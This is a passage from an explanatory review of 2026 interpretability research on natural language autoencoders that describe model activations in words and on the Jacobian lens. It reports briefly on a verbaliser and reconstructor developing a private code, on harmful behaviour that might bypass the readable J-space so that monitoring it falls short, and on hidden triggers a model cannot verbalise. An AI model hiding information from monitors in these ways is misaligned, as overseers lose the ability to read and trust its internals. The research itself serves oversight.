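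For this purpose, a dictionary can be incomplete and contain some false units, provided that researchers test the hypotheses they draw from it by other means. But the evidence consists mostly of selected successes, and Shi and colleagues note that the comparisons with probes don't measure the value of discovery. A fair test would give two groups of researchers the same model and the same time, but only one group a dictionary, and count how many of each group's discoveries are confirmed by experiments on the model.

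## Can a language model's internal state be put into words?

With a dictionary of latents, someone still has to work out what each latent means. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic published two methods that produce words directly. Natural language autoencoders, published in May, produce a few short paragraphs about one activation. The Jacobian lens, published in July, produces a ranked list of words. Both methods also give a figure for how much of the activation the words capture, but the two figures measure very different things.

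### An autoencoder with text in the middle

A sparse autoencoder passes an activation through a list of latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces that list with written English. The system has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, which stops at the layer the activation came from, predicts the activation from the description alone.

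An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never met a middle-layer activation where a word should be. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many passages. They trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This typically recovered 30–40% of the variance. The main training then repeats these steps:

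1. Take a batch of activations from the model under study, whose own weights never change, and scale each to length 1.
2. Have the verbaliser write descriptions of them.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a vector, and measure its squared distance from the original activation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor's weights slightly to reduce this error, as in ordinary training.
5. Adjust the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a low error more likely. Ordinary gradients can't pass back through a choice of words.

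In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation. If three of them give errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes descriptions like the first more likely and those like the third less likely. A further penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point, which helps the text stay readable. The error doesn't depend on whether the text is readable or true.

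For three Claude models, the finished descriptions recovered 60–80% of the variance in the models' activations. At 75%, the squared error is a quarter of the error from always guessing the average activation. The share recovered grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so longer training would probably increase it further.

### Checks against known answers

Researchers can check the descriptions when they already know part of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five such tests, measuring whether a grader could recover known facts or predict the model's behaviour from the descriptions. Scores rose during training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a text classification test. The tests show that the descriptions retain information, but not that they are the best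 place to find it, because a language model that read the original text would do well on all five.

Editing a description gives stronger evidence. Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model normally rhymes with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled. Still, the result shows that the description captured something that affected the model's choice of rhyme.

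Descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the team to look for and find training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

### Useful descriptions with false details

Many claims in the descriptions were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme were right more often than names or quotations, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They advise reading the descriptions for themes.

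*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. One language-model judge saw only an autoencoder's description and had to pick the true continuation of the original text from ten options. Another compared each claim in the description with the original text.

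| Model under study | True continuation picked | Claims the text contradicted or did not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

So the same descriptions were very informative but mostly unsupported. In one case, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

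The last column may overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation. The judge checked claims against the text so far, but an activation also reflects the model's prediction of what comes next. A claim about that prediction could be accurate even if nothing in the text so far supports it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen, Gemma and the Swiss open model Apertus, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstruction improved. The reason for the difference is unclear, but neither group found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

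### Why a false description can rebuild an activation

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurately rebuilding an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text may not describe the activation, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing it.

Suppose an activation is (0.98, 0.2, 0), where the first number stands for Korean history and the other two for two different kings. If the verbaliser often names the wrong king, the reconstructor does best to ignore the name and return (1, 0, 0) for any text about Korean history. The squared error is then about 0.04 whichever king the description names, so training does not penalise the false name.

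In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific claim at a time in the released Qwen autoencoder's descriptions to test whether each claim affected the reconstruction. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims had a detectable effect. That is a lower bound, because the test often missed even a topic that the activation was known to contain. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

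In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a reconstructor to choose between rival descriptions of an activation. It picked the right description over descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival description differed only by one false claim, it picked the right one 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing. Denamganaï also had to treat the verbaliser's own description as the true one, so any errors in it could have lowered the score.

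The two parts could also develop a private code. If the verbaliser always output "red" for blue things, the reconstructor could learn to decode "red" as blue, and the false word would then improve the reconstruction. Dingeto found such codes in all five ordinary training runs on artificial stories and markets, where every fact was known. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of the false wording. The large models show little sign of private codes so far, since rewording their descriptions barely affects the reconstruction.

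Squared error can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues describe four equally likely activations that point right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but right and left average to zero, so the lowest expected error is 2 with or without the description. They therefore also gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asked it to remove the noise, which "horizontal" does help with. In their three models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

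Dingeto instead trained the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read. In a small Pythia model, a new verbaliser then stated 44–46% of those facts correctly, compared with almost none before. This is a form of interpretability by design, and it covers only facts chosen in advance.

### From activations to likely words

The Jacobian lens, used in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), identifies which words a model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if an activation changed slightly in a given direction. It doesn't need a second model to write descriptions.

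A Jacobian is a table of slopes. This one records how a tiny change in each coordinate of the activation *h* alters each coordinate of the final layer's activation, at the same token and at all later ones. Averaging these tables over many positions in a thousand prompts gives one matrix *J* for each layer. The lens then skips the remaining layers and applies *J* followed by the model's usual output step:

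word scores = *W* × normalise(*Jh*)

Here *W* is the output head, and each row of *WJ* is a direction for one token, called its J-lens vector.

The lens averages each direction's effect across texts, so it can miss a direction whose effects cancel out. Suppose one direction raises the score of "dog" by 3 per unit in one text and by 1 in another, so its average effect is 2. A second direction raises the score by 4 per unit in the first text and lowers it by 4 in the second. Its average effect is zero, so the lens misses it, even though it changes the score more than the first direction does in both texts.

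A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its activations, so unrestricted sums of J-lens vectors could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative strengths. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that space, and the remainder is the difference between the activation and that point. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain.

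### Swapping a spider for an ant

One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers.

Gurnee and colleagues then measured how strongly each activation pointed along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two strengths, so strengths of 2 and 0.1 would become 0.1 and 2. They left the rest of the activation unchanged. After they did this at every token, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

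On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Across the successful trials, this swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the vectors for the two answers directly, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number of legs. If the swap had worked only because the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

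### Splitting a concept in two

J-lens vectors might be only one of many workable sets of directions. To compare them with the rest of the model's internal code, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. They asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of the variance. For a concept vector of length 1, this means the J-space component is about 0.25 long and the remainder about 0.97.

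The researchers asked the model to choose an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item in the same category, using one part of the concept vectors at a time.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials with the new item among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
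| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens strengths at their original values, the remainder had no effect. The 5% seen earlier had evidently come from later layers copying the concept back into the J-space.

The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, so the table doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size. The lens also selects directions for their effect on words, which gives those directions an advantage when the task is to name something. This objection applies less to a test of reasoning. On 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the J-space component of that step changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the relevant J-space strengths were held fixed.

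### Outside comments and a reproduction

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a little of its information available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic published outside researchers' responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see many parallels, but whether these bear on machine consciousness is disputed.

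They also point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own, because its directions overlap in the same units that carry everything else. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, but counting them can overstate the J-space's capacity, since many may be aspects of one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were visible at any moment across all the layers, and one or two in a single layer.

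Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI could be conscious, consider the J-space a rough approximation of whatever the model uses. For example, "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a vector, while "sheepdog" may have none. The researchers accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but they are not convinced that these form a single system. Vectors chosen for their influence on later words could have that influence for many unrelated reasons.

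Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, built a lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with two collaborators, using only 25 short prompts. Swaps changed the model's reports, but only weakly. The team reproduced the results for several languages and misspelled words well, but failed to reproduce those for rhyme planning and arithmetic, perhaps because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the Qwen results don't confirm the interpretation of the spider experiment. Nanda still considers the central claim well supported, and expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

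Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours directions whose effects grow and stay consistent as they spread through the network. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the lens as an average over expected future outputs and propose a change that recovers the correct intermediate concepts more often. The boundary of the J-space therefore depends partly on the method, and some of what now falls outside it may become readable with a better lens.

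### The part without ready wording

Some of what the lens misses can be put into words, but not into a single token. For example, the lens can show "prompt" and "injection" separately but has no vector for "prompt injection". Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express whole phrases, and Nanda's team found tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the lens when the model read puns and other ambiguous sentences. Pushing activations away from these tokens made the model recognise fewer of the puns. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies represent the same idea but have no single token with which the lens could show it.

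Other parts of the remainder affect the model's output independently of the words the lens displays. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered French when asked what language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the information it used to do that must have been somewhere the swap didn't change.

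Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, apart from those for words the model was about to produce, also affected some tasks much more than others. Scores on multiple-choice questions and judging sentiment hardly changed, while accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero in the strongest version of the test. A model can therefore do some tasks well without the part of its internal code that is easiest to read. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to make a model safe.

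The text autoencoders recover far more variance than the J-space holds, but this doesn't mean that most of the code has been put into words, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model's earlier layers. Given a description of a Spanish passage, it may regenerate many of the patterns that Spanish text usually produces, even if the description never mentions them. Some of the missing 20–40% may be noise or the result of too little training, so it doesn't measure what language cannot express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do think a model may be unable to verbalise some information, such as a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, which other methods can detect.

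Information can also become readable as words when a task requires it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions in the passage. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap did not change where the model broke its lines. The model already had the count in a form the lens could not read. Gurnee and colleagues have not found the mechanism that brings such information into the J-space, so nobody knows how much of the information outside it could be put into words by asking a suitable question.
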